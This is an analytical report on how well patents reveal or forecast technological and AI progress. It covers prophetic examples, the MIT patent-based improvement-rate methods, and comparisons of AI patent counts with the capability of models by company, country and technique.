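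Other claims are more substantive. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reproduces one, apparently from the Google DeepMind application in *Desjardins*, on teaching a model a new task without losing an old one. The system estimates the probability that each parameter's value after training on the first task is correct, and uses this to measure how important the parameter is to that task. A researcher could use that idea, but would have to run the experiment to find out how much of the old skill the model keeps.

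### Experiments that nobody has run

A patent can also contain results from imaginary experiments. Lawyers call these prophetic examples, and US rules allow them as long as the applicant does not describe the predicted results in the past tense. *Freilich on Prophetic Examples* (2019) quotes a made-up experiment from a granted patent, in which a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer takes the patented extract for three years and his tumour shrinks.

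Freilich, a law professor, used the rule about tenses to look for prophetic examples in over two million US patents in chemistry and biology. She estimated that 17% of the examples were prophetic, according to Written Description's *Freilich & Ouellette* (2019). Discover's *Scientists Are Citing Patents for Things That Don't Actually Exist* reports that nearly a quarter of the patents had at least one. Most examples are therefore presented as completed work, but a reader who ignores verb tenses will often mistake a prediction for a result. Freilich found that 99% of the scientific articles that cite prophetic examples treat them as fact.

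Real experiments in patents can be hard to assess too. In a random sample of 500 life-science patents and applications with experimental results, Freilich found that most gave neither a sample size nor any statistical analysis.

These findings matter most to an analyst looking for signs of dangerous biological research, where a sentence like "the protein binds to its target" may be a prediction. Freilich's figures don't cover software, where tense is probably a poorer guide because applicants tend to describe a program in the present tense whether or not they have written it.

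### Speculative claims from AI

AI could add many more untested ideas to the record, because a model can propose molecules or devices far faster than anyone can test them. Rai worries that speculators will use it to claim inventions before more careful researchers have finished their experiments. Even an unpatented idea, once public, counts as existing knowledge whether or not anyone has checked it, and can prevent a later researcher from patenting a version that works.

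An applicant's explanation is also becoming a less reliable guide to whether an invention works. *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from Stanford Law School, describes a study in which researchers asked AI tools how to implement technologies that nobody had yet shown to work. None of the tools found a workable solution, but they wrote plausible descriptions, often good enough to satisfy examiners' current level of scrutiny. Newer models may be better at engineering, but they can presumably also write more convincing descriptions of inventions that don't work.

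Rai's warning about a flood of speculative claims is largely a prediction. Her data address a related problem, that patents conceal AI's role in an invention. Her team used a database of venture capital investments, companies' promotional material and earlier studies to identify drug companies that emphasise AI in their research. It then read their non-software patents up to December 2023. Only 4 of the 135 patents on molecules and other biological products mentioned AI. Most of the patents on molecules went straight from the biological target to a group of molecules that would supposedly act on it.

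Companies have legal reasons not to disclose that software suggested a molecule. US law requires a human inventor, and an examiner might consider the molecule obvious if software had suggested it. Conventional drug patents also contain little about how researchers found the molecule, although Rai found somewhat more in a sample of 50. The small-molecule patents from AI companies also contained significantly less discussion of tests in living animals than those from conventional companies.

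Patents would badly mislead a forecaster who wants to know how much AI is speeding up biology. Someone who counted mentions of AI would conclude that it contributed to 3% of these inventions, even though Rai's team chose the companies because they use AI.

### Broad drafts and narrow patents

Patent applicants usually claim more than they expect to be granted. A product infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists, so a claim that lists fewer features can cover more competing products. If the examiner objects, the applicant can narrow the claim with details from the original description but can't add new technical content. Applicants therefore have reason to start with a broad claim and a long description, and the resulting application tends to overstate what they have invented.

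Adept's patent seems to have followed this course. Its abstract describes a system that intercepts actions, saves the screen, translates the actions and builds a data set, without specifying the technology for any step. The granted claim adds a transformer with "multi-head attention", text of any length, images of any resolution, and software on the user's computer. The applicant probably added these features to overcome the examiner's objections, since an abstract often resembles the first claim as filed, and the patent office sent the applicant a 27-page response in December 2024.

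The granted claim sounds more advanced than the abstract, but it is only narrower. The multi-head attention it specifies is a standard part of the transformer that Google published in 2017. The description still lists dozens of techniques that the system might use, from linear regression to "various ChatGPT versions". Lists like this keep the owner's options open, but they also make the patent turn up in keyword searches for techniques that its inventors may never have tried.

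The correspondence between the examiner and the applicant can correct some of these impressions. In the United States, anyone can normally read it once the application is public. The examiner cites earlier documents that disclose parts of the invention, and the applicant has to explain what is different. Someone who read only the main claim of Meta's later headset application might credit Meta with a larger advance than the examiner did. Adept's patent lists papers from 2023 and 2024 on agents that use websites, which show that other groups were working on the same problem.

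Applicants sometimes submit test results to answer an objection, and these can be the most useful part of the record. More often, the applicant and examiner argue about wording and law. Prosecution Insights reproduces a response on an AI coding application in which the examiner withdrew a rejection after the applicant amended the claims, then asked for a more consistent description of "simulated incomplete examples of completed computer program code". That phrase reveals something about the method, but the exchange doesn't show whether the model writes good code. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) reports that the panel in that case called the earlier rejection "troubling" because AI is important to US interests, which is a judgement about policy. Examiners compare documents and don't run the invention, so even a patent that survives a hard examination may describe a system that works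 badly.

### The case for reading claims

Claims are more useful as evidence of what a team is trying to do. Adept's patent describes several kinds of training data, including videos of people using software and records of the agent's own attempts, which a person would select based on how well the agent did. This shows that Adept planned for agents to learn first from people and then from their own best work. If a company applied for a patent on training an agent with recordings of skilled hackers breaking into networks, an analyst should take notice even if the application gave no success rate.

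Patents also name their inventors, which can help an analyst identify a team at a company that publishes few papers. Three of the nine people on Adept's patent also wrote the company's 2023 post introducing its Fuyu-8B model. But the newsletter article *Claude Controls Computers* reports that Amazon hired leaders and staff from Adept in July 2024, so some of the inventors may work for Amazon, while Anthropic owns the patent.

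A patent gives early warning only if it reveals something before other sources do. Meta's headset method, Google's transformer and OpenAI's image generator all appeared in papers before their patent documents became public. Four of Adept's eight provisional applications have the same or nearly the same titles as posts the company had published between September 2023 and January 2024. The "Adept Recorder" could be an exception, since none of the Adept posts cited in the patent mentions it in the title, but Adept may have described it elsewhere.

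A drug from Insilico Medicine comes closer than the earlier examples, but it is not a documented case of a patent disclosing an AI technique before any other source either. Rai reports that the company first filed its patent on the molecule in 2019, and on the usual timetable the application would have become public by mid-2021. The company's paper on how it used AI to find the target and design the molecule appeared in 2024. A reader of the application might have learned about the chemistry three years before the paper came out, but not that AI was behind it.

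## Forecasting technical progress from patent data

A single patent shows little about how well an invention works, but a large group of patents may show how fast a technology is improving. Researchers at MIT have developed this idea furthest, and their results are the best evidence that patents can predict technical progress.

They start from the observation that many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year:

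q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance at time t, q₀ is performance at an earlier time t₀, and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles about every ten years when k is 0.07, or 7%, and about every two years when k is 0.36, which is roughly Moore's law for computer chips.

Anyone who knows k can project a technology's future performance. Measuring k directly requires years of performance records, which most technologies don't have, but nearly all of them have patents.

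### Which features of patents go with fast improvement

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, studied 28 technologies with known improvement rates, from milling machines to wireless communication. They found the patents for each technology by looking for overlaps between the US and international classification systems. For milling machines, they used patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

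They then calculated ten features of each group of patents and compared them with the improvement rates. The table gives eight of the ten.

| Feature of the patents | What it stands for | Correlation with improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years | Importance and quick use | 0.76 |
| Average publication date of the patents they cite | Newness and quick use | 0.72 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | Slow use of new knowledge | −0.59 |
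| Average publication year | Newness | 0.54 |
| Citations received in total | Importance | 0.48 |
| Number of patents | Effort | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | Closeness to science | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Share of citations that go to other fields | Breadth | 0.11 (not significant) |

The number of patents in a technology, which is what most commentary on AI patents reports, was a poor guide to how fast the technology improved. Wind turbines have more US patents than MRI scanners, for example, but MRI improved about five times as fast. How quickly later inventors used the patents was a much better guide. The sample included only 28 technologies, so a moderate link between patent counts and improvement could exist without showing up clearly.

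Benson and Magee's best equation combined citations within three years with the average publication year and explained 64% of the variation in improvement rates. The current coefficients are in *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016), which replaced the original table. Benson and Magee say that an experienced user can produce an estimate in under three hours, while collecting performance data might take more than 30. Doyne Farmer, who studies technological forecasting and did not take part in the research, thought the methods should be useful to any organisation considering investments in technology, according to the World Economic Forum (2015).

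The equation would be risky to apply to AI today because it predicts faster progress when patents are newer. The average publication years in the sample ran from about 1995 to 2007. A group of patents with an average publication year of 2022 would be far outside that range and would get a high predicted rate partly because of its date.

Benson and Magee also tested whether their results would have held earlier by using only older patents. The two strongest features still correlated with improvement when the patent data ended as early as 2001, 12 years before their 2013 cut-off. They call this a promising amount of predictive capability, but it is weaker than a real forecast because the improvement rates cover long periods, much of them before 2001. For eight of the 28 technologies, the performance data stops before 2001, so the patents could only "predict" improvement that had already happened.

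### Centrality in the citation network

Counting the citations a patent receives in its first three years means waiting three years. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found a predictor that avoids this wait. It uses the position of a technology's patents in the network of all US patent citations.

Their measure, centrality, treats citations as paths along which knowledge travels. *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough*, a study of gene-editing patents, explains it with three patents, A, B and C. If knowledge can pass from A to C through B, that path counts towards B's centrality. A patent's raw score is the number of paths that run through it:

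centrality = paths leading in × paths leading out

If five paths lead into B and four lead out, B scores 20.

Raw scores favour older patents, and fields where applicants cite heavily. To correct for this, Triulzi and colleagues shuffled the citations at random 1,000 times, keeping the number of citations between each pair of technical classes and years the same. They then compared each patent's real score with its shuffled ones:

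z = (real score − average shuffled score) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled scores

Finally, they ranked each patent against others from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. A new patent has no later citations yet, so they used the average rank of the older patents it cites. An analyst can calculate this as soon as the patent comes out.

Their equation for the improvement rate is approximately:

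k ≈ 1.1 × e^(6.22c − 4.97)

Here c is the technology's average centrality, and the factor of 1.1 roughly corrects for having fitted the equation to logarithms. Batteries have a c of 0.441, which gives a k of about 12%. Raising c by only 0.1 nearly doubles the predicted rate, so the many irrelevant patents that searches for AI patents often include could change the prediction greatly.

The researchers tested the method by fitting an equation to 15 of their 30 technologies, chosen at random, and predicting the improvement rates of the other 15. They repeated this with new random halves, and with only the patents granted up to each year through 2015. Centrality gave more accurate and stable predictions than any other feature they tried. Across all 30 technologies, it accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates.

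This is good evidence that patents can substitute for missing performance data. But the test held back technologies rather than future years of performance, so it doesn't show that patents can be used to predict when a technology's progress is about to speed up.

Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the observed and predicted improvement rates side by side in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The predictions come from the final equation, which they fitted to all 30 technologies, so errors for a new technology would probably be somewhat larger.

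| Technology | Measure of performance | Observed rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless communication | Data per second | 50% | 43% |
| Computer processors | Transistors per chip | 36% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 33% | 102% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 29% | 12% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 10% | 16% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7% | 12% |
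| Milling machines | Power relative to accuracy | 3% | 4% |

For 21 of the 30 technologies, the predicted rate of improvement is within a factor of two of the observed rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fast-improving technology, such as wireless communication, from a slow-improving one, such as milling machines, and a company choosing where to invest might not need more accuracy than that.

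A forecaster who needs a date has a harder time. The wait for a given improvement is:

time = ln(required performance ÷ current performance) ÷ k

The watts that solar panels provide per dollar double in about seven years at the observed rate and in about four years at the predicted rate.

The largest error in percentage points is for electronic computation, the technology in the sample closest to AI. From its patents, the method estimated that computing speed doubled about every eight months, but it actually doubled about every two years. The method correctly identified computation as fast-improving but overestimated its rate of improvement about threefold.

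### Predictions for nearly every technology

In 2021, Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the predictions from 30 technologies, which covered less than 15% of US patents, to 1,757, which cover 97%. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that more than 80% of the technologies were predicted to improve by less than 25% a year. The predicted rates ranged from 2% for mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles to 216% for "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels." Most of the technologies predicted to improve faster than computer chips were based on software and algorithms. As in the earlier research, the number of patents was not a strong indicator of how fast a technology improves.

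The predictions therefore put software in the right part of the ranking well before ChatGPT was released. This would have been useful to someone who expected software to improve no faster than engines or batteries. But information exchange systems, drones and web services are different technologies, and knowing that software is improving quickly isn't enough to identify a dangerous capability.

METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons, 3.6 months, is equivalent to a k of about 2.3, or 230% a year. That is close to the 216% for the fastest technology, though the two rates may not be comparable.

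The match is probably a coincidence. The 216% figure is for information exchange systems, not language models, and any improvement rate depends on what is measured. If a machine's speed rises at a rate of 10% a year and its cost falls at the same rate, its speed per dollar improves at 20%. Task length is a reasonable measure of AI capability, but nobody knows how to convert it into the units the patent equation was trained on, which range from watts per dollar to transistors per chip.

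METR's figures also show the rate changing. Its 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time corresponds to a k of about 120%, half the more recent rate. The patent method assigns each technology a single rate, on the assumption that the pace stays fairly steady. Even a forecast that used the right rate for AI in 2025 would have been badly wrong by late 2026.

Singh and colleagues' predictions are mostly untested, because nobody has long performance records for the technologies they cover. Singh told MIT News that such measurements have "rarely, if ever, been made" in large fields such as software. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method, since they founded a company, TechNext, to develop it and applied for a patent on it.

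### Scoring patents by their text

Citations depend on what applicants and examiners choose to cite. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, looked at the wording of patents instead. They reasoned that an important patent should differ from the patents before it and resemble the ones after it, because later inventors take up its ideas. In simplified form:

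importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

A patent with an average similarity of 0.1 to earlier patents and 0.3 to later ones scores 3. A patent on a familiar gadget might average 0.3 for both, and one on an eccentric idea that nobody takes up might average 0.1 for both, so each would score 1.

Kelly and colleagues treated the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs and built an index of them going back to 1840. The index was driven mainly by electricity and transport in the 1880s, electricity and chemicals between the world wars, and computing and communications since the 1980s. This is a believable history of American technology, and the scores also correlate with existing measures of patent quality. Papanikolaou said in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* that the team wanted to explain why productivity differs over time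 and between companies, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if a score takes years to calculate.

Early warning from patents is difficult because, on the day an application is published, an analyst can calculate only its similarity to earlier patents. Eccentric ideas and breakthroughs look the same by this measure, since both differ from what came before. Many of Masayoshi Son's 630 ideas might score as novel at this stage, including the ones he expected to fail.

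Google, for example, first filed a patent application on the transformer in May 2017. If an analyst compared it with patents from the next five years, the last applications, filed in May 2022, would not become public until November 2023, 18 months after filing and a year after the release of ChatGPT. A shorter comparison would give an answer sooner, but it would use fewer later patents, and most inventors would have had little time to build on the idea.

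The choice of software also affects the scores. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of measuring the similarity of patents against the judgements of experts and non-experts. Recent language models matched people's judgements much better than older methods that count distinctive words. A language model can identify patents that describe the same idea in different words, which should help in a field whose vocabulary changes as fast as AI's. Even with a better model, though, the scores can't be calculated until the later patents exist.

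### Detecting technologies as they emerge

Governments have tried to automate the search for new technologies. The best-known attempt is FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. The programme funded teams to build software that would scan large numbers of scientific papers and patents and identify technical ideas that were about to become important.

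A system like this has to flag ideas before their growth is obvious. Once hundreds of groups are working on an idea, an analyst could find it in a conference programme. To judge the system, an agency would need to know how many of the flagged ideas became important, how many important ideas it missed, and how far ahead of human experts it was.

Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, studied the narrower problem of how to identify important patents early. They started with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to citations from important patents. They then adjusted each score for the patent's age, so that older patents did not rank higher just because they had had decades to collect citations. The adjusted score identified significant patents earlier than ordinary PageRank or a count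 of citations.

Research has found that patents collect citations significantly more slowly than scientific papers, which makes important patents harder to spot early. Papers will therefore probably give analysts an earlier signal than patents, at least in fields where researchers publish.

Network studies of AI patents are often out of date when they appear. *Knowledge flows from science to AI technology* came out in February 2026 but covers filings only up to 2021. It ranks technical categories by how strongly they connect with others in AI patents. The machine learning category ranked first in 2017–2021 but in none of the earlier periods, which go back to 2002. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, so an analyst watching for a new leader in this ranking would have noticed the change years late.

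Another approach extends the trend in the patents themselves. *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents* fits two S-shaped growth curves to AI patents from EU countries, one for deep learning and one for older techniques. The combined curve follows past patenting closely, apart from a period in the early 1990s. It predicts that deep learning patents will peak at over 20 a day and begin to slow around the first quarter of 2025, with a margin of error of only months.

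That margin is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty that remains if the S-shaped curve is right. Such a curve has to level off eventually, so the model could estimate when deep learning patenting would slow but could not allow for it speeding up again. WIPO's worldwide count of new generative AI patent families doubled in 2025. That count covers different countries and a narrower field, so it does not directly refute the forecast, but it shows how a new product can start another wave of patenting with no sign of it in earlier patents.

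Even a correct forecast of patenting could mislead someone interested in AI capabilities. Deep learning patenting in the EU may have slowed in early 2025, but AI's ability to complete long tasks grew faster than before.

### Whether the methods carry over to AI

The MIT method needs a set of patents on a single technology, which Triulzi and Magee define as products that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. Batteries fit this definition well, but language models use the same principles for many functions, including writing programs, translating, looking for security flaws and suggesting experiments. An analyst can collect patents on language models, but the method would predict one rate of improvement for all of these abilities, even if hacking were improving much faster than translation.

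Patent data also omits inventions that companies keep secret, but Benson and Magee reasonably argue that this did little harm to their results. Because improvement rates are hard to measure precisely, they estimated that even a perfect theory would explain only 80–84% of the variation. Their best equation explained 64%. Measurement error therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall, and secrecy is only one of several possible causes of the rest, which also include imperfect patent searches.

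But this conclusion comes from technologies that companies patent routinely. The smallest group studied contained 154 patents and the largest nearly 150,000. OpenAI has filed few patent applications, and DeepSeek's one known application is Chinese, so it would not appear in a network of US patents.

A network measure can still work when some inventions go unpatented. If one battery company keeps a method secret, its competitors' patents may still show that the field is building quickly on new knowledge. The measure works less well if the leading companies are the ones that don't file, because the average for AI would then mostly reflect companies that build products on other people's models.

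Patent citation networks also miss ideas that spread through papers. AI developers learned about the transformer from Google's paper, well before the patent application was published. The same gap may have affected the forecast for genome sequencing. In Benson and Magee's sample, 93% of genome sequencing patents cited scientific papers or other non-patent literature, the highest share of any technology, and the predicted rate of improvement was less than half the observed rate. AI is more like genome sequencing than like milling machines in its reliance on papers, but this is only one case, and the share of scientific citations did not predict improvement across the whole sample.

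Developers can also improve AI models through scale, by training them with more computing power and data, without inventing anything they could patent. Scale matters for batteries and solar panels too, since they become cheaper as factories produce more of them, and the method still ranked them sensibly. But scaling up is slower for manufacturers, who usually need years to build enough factories to lower the price of solar panels, while a well-funded lab can decide to make its next training run several times larger. Patents on chips may show that computing is getting cheaper, but not that a lab has decided to buy much more of it.

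Finally, even with a correct improvement rate, a forecaster can predict a date only if they can measure both current performance and the performance that would be dangerous. For solar panels, watts per dollar measures both current and target performance. For help with biological weapons, the relevant abilities might include planning experiments, explaining failures and finding obscure methods. A model could be strong in one and weak in another, so a forecaster can't use a percentage improvement in "AI" to predict when the combination becomes dangerous.

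Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these methods against measured AI capability. Such a test should be possible for tasks like speech recognition and translation, where researchers have recorded scores for years. An analyst could use patents granted through 2015 to predict how fast performance on each task would improve, then compare the predictions with later scores.

The closest thing to a test is a study that applied Triulzi and colleagues' equation to subfields of AI, using about 20,000 US patents granted up to September 2020. The researchers used patents because AI has no overall measure of performance, so they had no observed rates of improvement to check their predictions against. Their results highlighted rule-based machine learning, knowledge representation, multi-task learning and meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. The last two were arguably successes,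 since language models handle many tasks and can learn new ones from a few examples, but it is harder to argue this for rule-based machine learning. None of the four would have led a forecaster to expect a general-purpose chatbot that could also find security flaws.

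## AI patents compared with measured model capability

Existing data allow a simpler check than a proper test of the MIT method on AI. If patents measure capability, the companies, countries and techniques with the most AI patents should also be behind the most capable models. Several recent economics papers make a similar assumption about companies.

### Patents as a stand-in for capability

Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied how AI changes the skills that Chinese listed companies ask for in job advertisements. They needed a number for each company's AI capability, and used its accumulated AI patent applications:

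stock this year = 0.85 × stock last year + new applications this year

The 0.85 reflects a common assumption in innovation research that knowledge loses 15% of its value each year. A company with a stock of 100 that stopped filing would have 85 after one year and about 44 after five. Chen and colleagues call patents a "more direct and stable proxy" for technological capability than job advertisements or surveys. Applying the formula to only the US applications that IFI CLAIMS reports for 2025 gives Samsung a capability score about 25 times OpenAI's.

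Chen and colleagues relied on differences in how readily Chinese examiners approve patents to show that AI capability causes the change in job advertisements. A company whose applications happen to go to lenient examiners gets more patents, and they treat this as a chance increase in its AI capability. But the company had already made the invention when it applied, so a lenient examiner doesn't change what its AI can do. The patent might help the company raise money to spend on AI, but that is a different and slower effect.

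Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, rated 1,800 Chinese start-ups by how often AI came up in their job advertisements, social media articles and news coverage. Start-ups might exaggerate to attract investors, so Wang and Wu checked the ratings against each company's total number of AI patents, which they call its "actual AI capability". They left out companies with no patents of any kind, and so excluded many of the companies for which patents would be most misleading.

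The paper reports a strong correlation, but its figures suggest a weak one. Job advertisements explained 6.2% of the variation in AI patents, news reports 2.5% and social media articles 0.6%. With over 4,400 observations, even a link this weak is statistically significant. The text, the patents or both must be poor measures of capability.

Other economists have doubts about patents. *Follow the money* (2024) objects that companies often don't patent software and that patent databases are out of date, and uses the products of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator instead. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of ways to measure AI use, points out that patent data can identify companies that develop AI but not those that buy it. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) also leaves patents out of its index of AI capability, but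 only because it already uses them to measure something else.

Patents may still be good enough for much of this economic research. Economists usually study ordinary companies, many of which do no AI research, and a company that triples its AI patent applications has probably hired some AI researchers. Economists can also compare each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences in secrecy between companies. A forecaster of dangerous capabilities has to compare the few frontier companies with one another, so those differences matter a lot.

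### Companies

The table compares eight companies. The patent figures come from IFI CLAIMS, except Alibaba's, which IPWatchdog reports from the same study. The other figures come from Stanford HAI. Notable models are those the research group Epoch AI lists for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or frequent citation. Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and its scores work roughly like chess ratings.

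| Company | US AI patent applications, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Arena score of best model, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 0 or 1 | Not listed |
| Google | 671 | 12 | 1,494 |
| Microsoft | 585 | 0 or 1 | Not listed |
| OpenAI | 27 | 19 | 1,481 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1,503 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 11 | 1,449 |
| xAI | 0 | 5 | 1,495 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4 | 1,424 |

The patent counts may not all cover the same category. IFI CLAIMS describes its figures for Samsung, Google and Microsoft as AI applications, but doesn't say whether its figures for the smaller developers cover only AI. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports no AI-related filings for xAI and DeepSeek. The difference hardly matters for companies that make little except AI. If some of Alibaba's four applications aren't about AI, its AI count is even lower, and it still ranks near the bottom.

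Alibaba's figure is suspiciously low for such a large company. IFI CLAIMS may have missed applications filed under subsidiaries' names, and US applications are also a poor way to measure a Chinese company. WIPO counts 353 generative AI patent families for Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

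rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's rank for patents and its rank for notable models. Samsung, for example, is first for patents and tied with Microsoft for last place in notable models, so its d is 6.5. The squared differences add up to 90, which gives a correlation of about −0.07, or −0.08 after an adjustment for ties. Knowing one of these companies' patent rank would not have helped anyone guess its rank for notable models.

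This result depends heavily on which companies are in the table. Without Samsung and Microsoft, the correlation is 0.87. Adding IBM, Nvidia and Qualcomm to the original eight lowers it to −0.40, because those three file hundreds of applications but had few notable models in 2025. Even if the eight were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

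The companies are also all among the largest filers or the best-known developers, and choosing them this way tends to create a negative correlation. Including the thousands of companies with few patents and no notable models would raise it. A single year may also be unrepresentative. Microsoft has produced 42 notable models since 2014, more than any company except Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Among the six companies that compete to build leading models, those that file more patents also release more notable models. This correlation of 0.87 is the best evidence here in favour of patents, but a larger company can do more of both. When we rank the same six by the Arena score of their best model, the correlation with patents is only about 0.26. xAI had no patent applications, yet its best model scored one point above Google's. Patents may therefore give some idea of how many notable models a developer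 releases, but a much poorer idea of how good its best model is. This conclusion is tentative because it is based on only six companies.

The timing is clearer in OpenAI's case. In early 2023, its best model scored 1,322 on Arena and Google's scored 1,117, according to Stanford HAI. If Arena scores behave like chess ratings, a gap between two models translates into a win rate:

share of votes for the stronger model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

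Users would have preferred OpenAI's answer about 76% of the time. Google had far more patents, and most of OpenAI's came after its success, including 35 applications worldwide in 2025 by IFI CLAIMS's count. Someone who expected patents to come before success would have expected Google to be ahead. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had hardly any patents to compare with their models' capability.

### Countries

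China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. But according to Stanford HAI, US organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 30. Relative to its share of patents, the United States produced about ten times as many notable models as China. The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 59 and 35 instead, which is almost the same ratio.

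Part of the difference comes from who owns the patents. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), which matches AI patents from 2010 to 2023 with their owners, finds that educational organisations make up less than 3% of the owners but hold more than 18% of the patents. In China, universities are among the leading filers. But universities now rarely build leading models on their own. Of the 95 notable models produced in 2025, only one came from universities without a company's help.

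Other countries show no clear pattern. South Korea has the most AI patents per person and ranked third for notable models, with five. Luxembourg comes second for patents per person but has no models on Stanford HAI's chart for 2025. Its patent count is probably high because multinational companies register patents there. Japan also has no models on the chart, although it ranked third for generative AI patents that year, largely because of SoftBank.

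#### Adjusting for citations

Ranking countries by patent citations matches their ranking by model capability more closely than ranking them by patent counts does. Stanford HAI reports that US patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of patents in 2024 suggests that a US patent is almost 11 times as influential as a Chinese one.

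That comparison is unfair because it sets 15 years of citations against a single year of patents. China's share of patents has grown quickly, so its patents are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. *Owning the Intelligence* gives totals for a longer period from the same database. Between 2010 and 2023, Chinese owners received 220,463 AI patents (53%) and US owners 80,371 (19%), out of roughly 414,000. Using these totals reduces the US advantage to about five citations per US patent for every one per Chinese patent.

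Even that probably exaggerates the difference in quality. US patents are still older on average, and patents mostly cite others from the same country. US law also requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know of, which makes their citation lists longer. Citations do correct for some worthless patents, but the United States would have some lead in this ranking even if its inventions were no better.

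The two main sources also seem to disagree about which country is learning from the other. Stanford HAI finds that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite US patents far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on recent US technology than US inventors do on Chinese technology. They adjust for the number of patents available to cite:

propensity = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)

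Suppose Chinese inventors cite US patents 200 times and Chinese patents 400 times, choosing from 1 million US patents and 4 million Chinese ones. The propensity is 2, so they are twice as likely to cite any given US patent as any given Chinese one, even though they cite Chinese patents more often in total. Both findings can therefore be true. The adjusted measure is better for judging where inventors find their ideas, and it suggests that many Chinese patents build on US work.

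#### Whether China's patents foretold its catch-up

Chinese models caught up quickly. In May 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 on Arena, while the best Chinese model scored less than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By the Elo formula used in chess, users would have preferred GPT-4's answer at least 85% of the time. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of the leading US model. The gap has since varied, and in March 2026 it was 39 points, or 2.7%. With that gap, users would prefer the US model about 56% of the time.

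China's AI patents had surged before this. By Fang and colleagues' count, China overtook the United States in AI patents granted per year in 2020. AI's share of all Chinese patents rose from 3% in 2014 to about 20% in 2023, while its share of US patents rose from 15% to 21%. The change in share is better evidence than the number of AI patents, because general patent subsidies should not affect the share. A forecaster who took it as a sign of a large national effort, and predicted that China would close much of the gap, would have been right.

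The same forecaster would have struggled to say when China would catch up. In 2023, China received almost four times as many AI patents as the United States, but its best models were still far behind. Patents gave no reason to expect near parity in early 2025 rather than in 2021 or 2030, or to expect China to draw level without moving far ahead.

Most of the largest filers were also not the companies that closed the gap. WIPO lists Tencent, the insurer Ping An, Baidu and the electricity company State Grid among the largest owners of generative AI patents. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models in 2025 shows one from Baidu and does not include the other three. DeepSeek, which had four, has almost no patents. A likely explanation is that patents and models had common causes, such as a growing number of trained engineers and government support for AI. If so, patents could give early warning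 of a country's progress without containing the inventions responsible for it.

China's patents came before its catch-up, but this is one country and one event. Another limitation is that Fang and colleagues count patents by the office that granted them, so their US total includes many from foreign companies such as Samsung and Canon.

### Techniques

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. By WIPO's count, generative adversarial networks, an older image-making technique, still had 2.7 times as many new patent families as language models that year, so ranking techniques by patents would have wrongly put the older technique first.

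| Subject of the patents | Families published in 2023 | Families published in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 881 | Over 14,100 | 16-fold |
| Diffusion models | 441 | Nearly 4,000 | 9-fold |
| Variational autoencoders | 562 | Over 2,370 | 4.2-fold |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2-fold |
| All generative AI | About 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7-fold |

WIPO used the same analytical framework as in its 2024 report, so figures from the two years should be broadly comparable, though its search for language models is wider than its other searches.

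Adversarial networks still had more patents in 2025 than in 2023, although WIPO says they are no longer at the technological forefront. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, had replaced them in the best-known image generators. OpenAI had described a diffusion-based image generator in April 2022, but in 2023 diffusion models still had less than a fifth as many new patent families as adversarial networks. Companies evidently keep patenting uses of a technique long after the leading developers have moved on.

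Growth in patents is a better guide to which technique is ahead than the total number. Patents on language models grew 16-fold in two years, while those on adversarial networks just over doubled. WIPO noted in its 2024 report that language model patents were growing quickly and that growth in adversarial network patents was slowing. But by then GPT-4 had been available for over a year, and anyone using it could see that language models were ahead.

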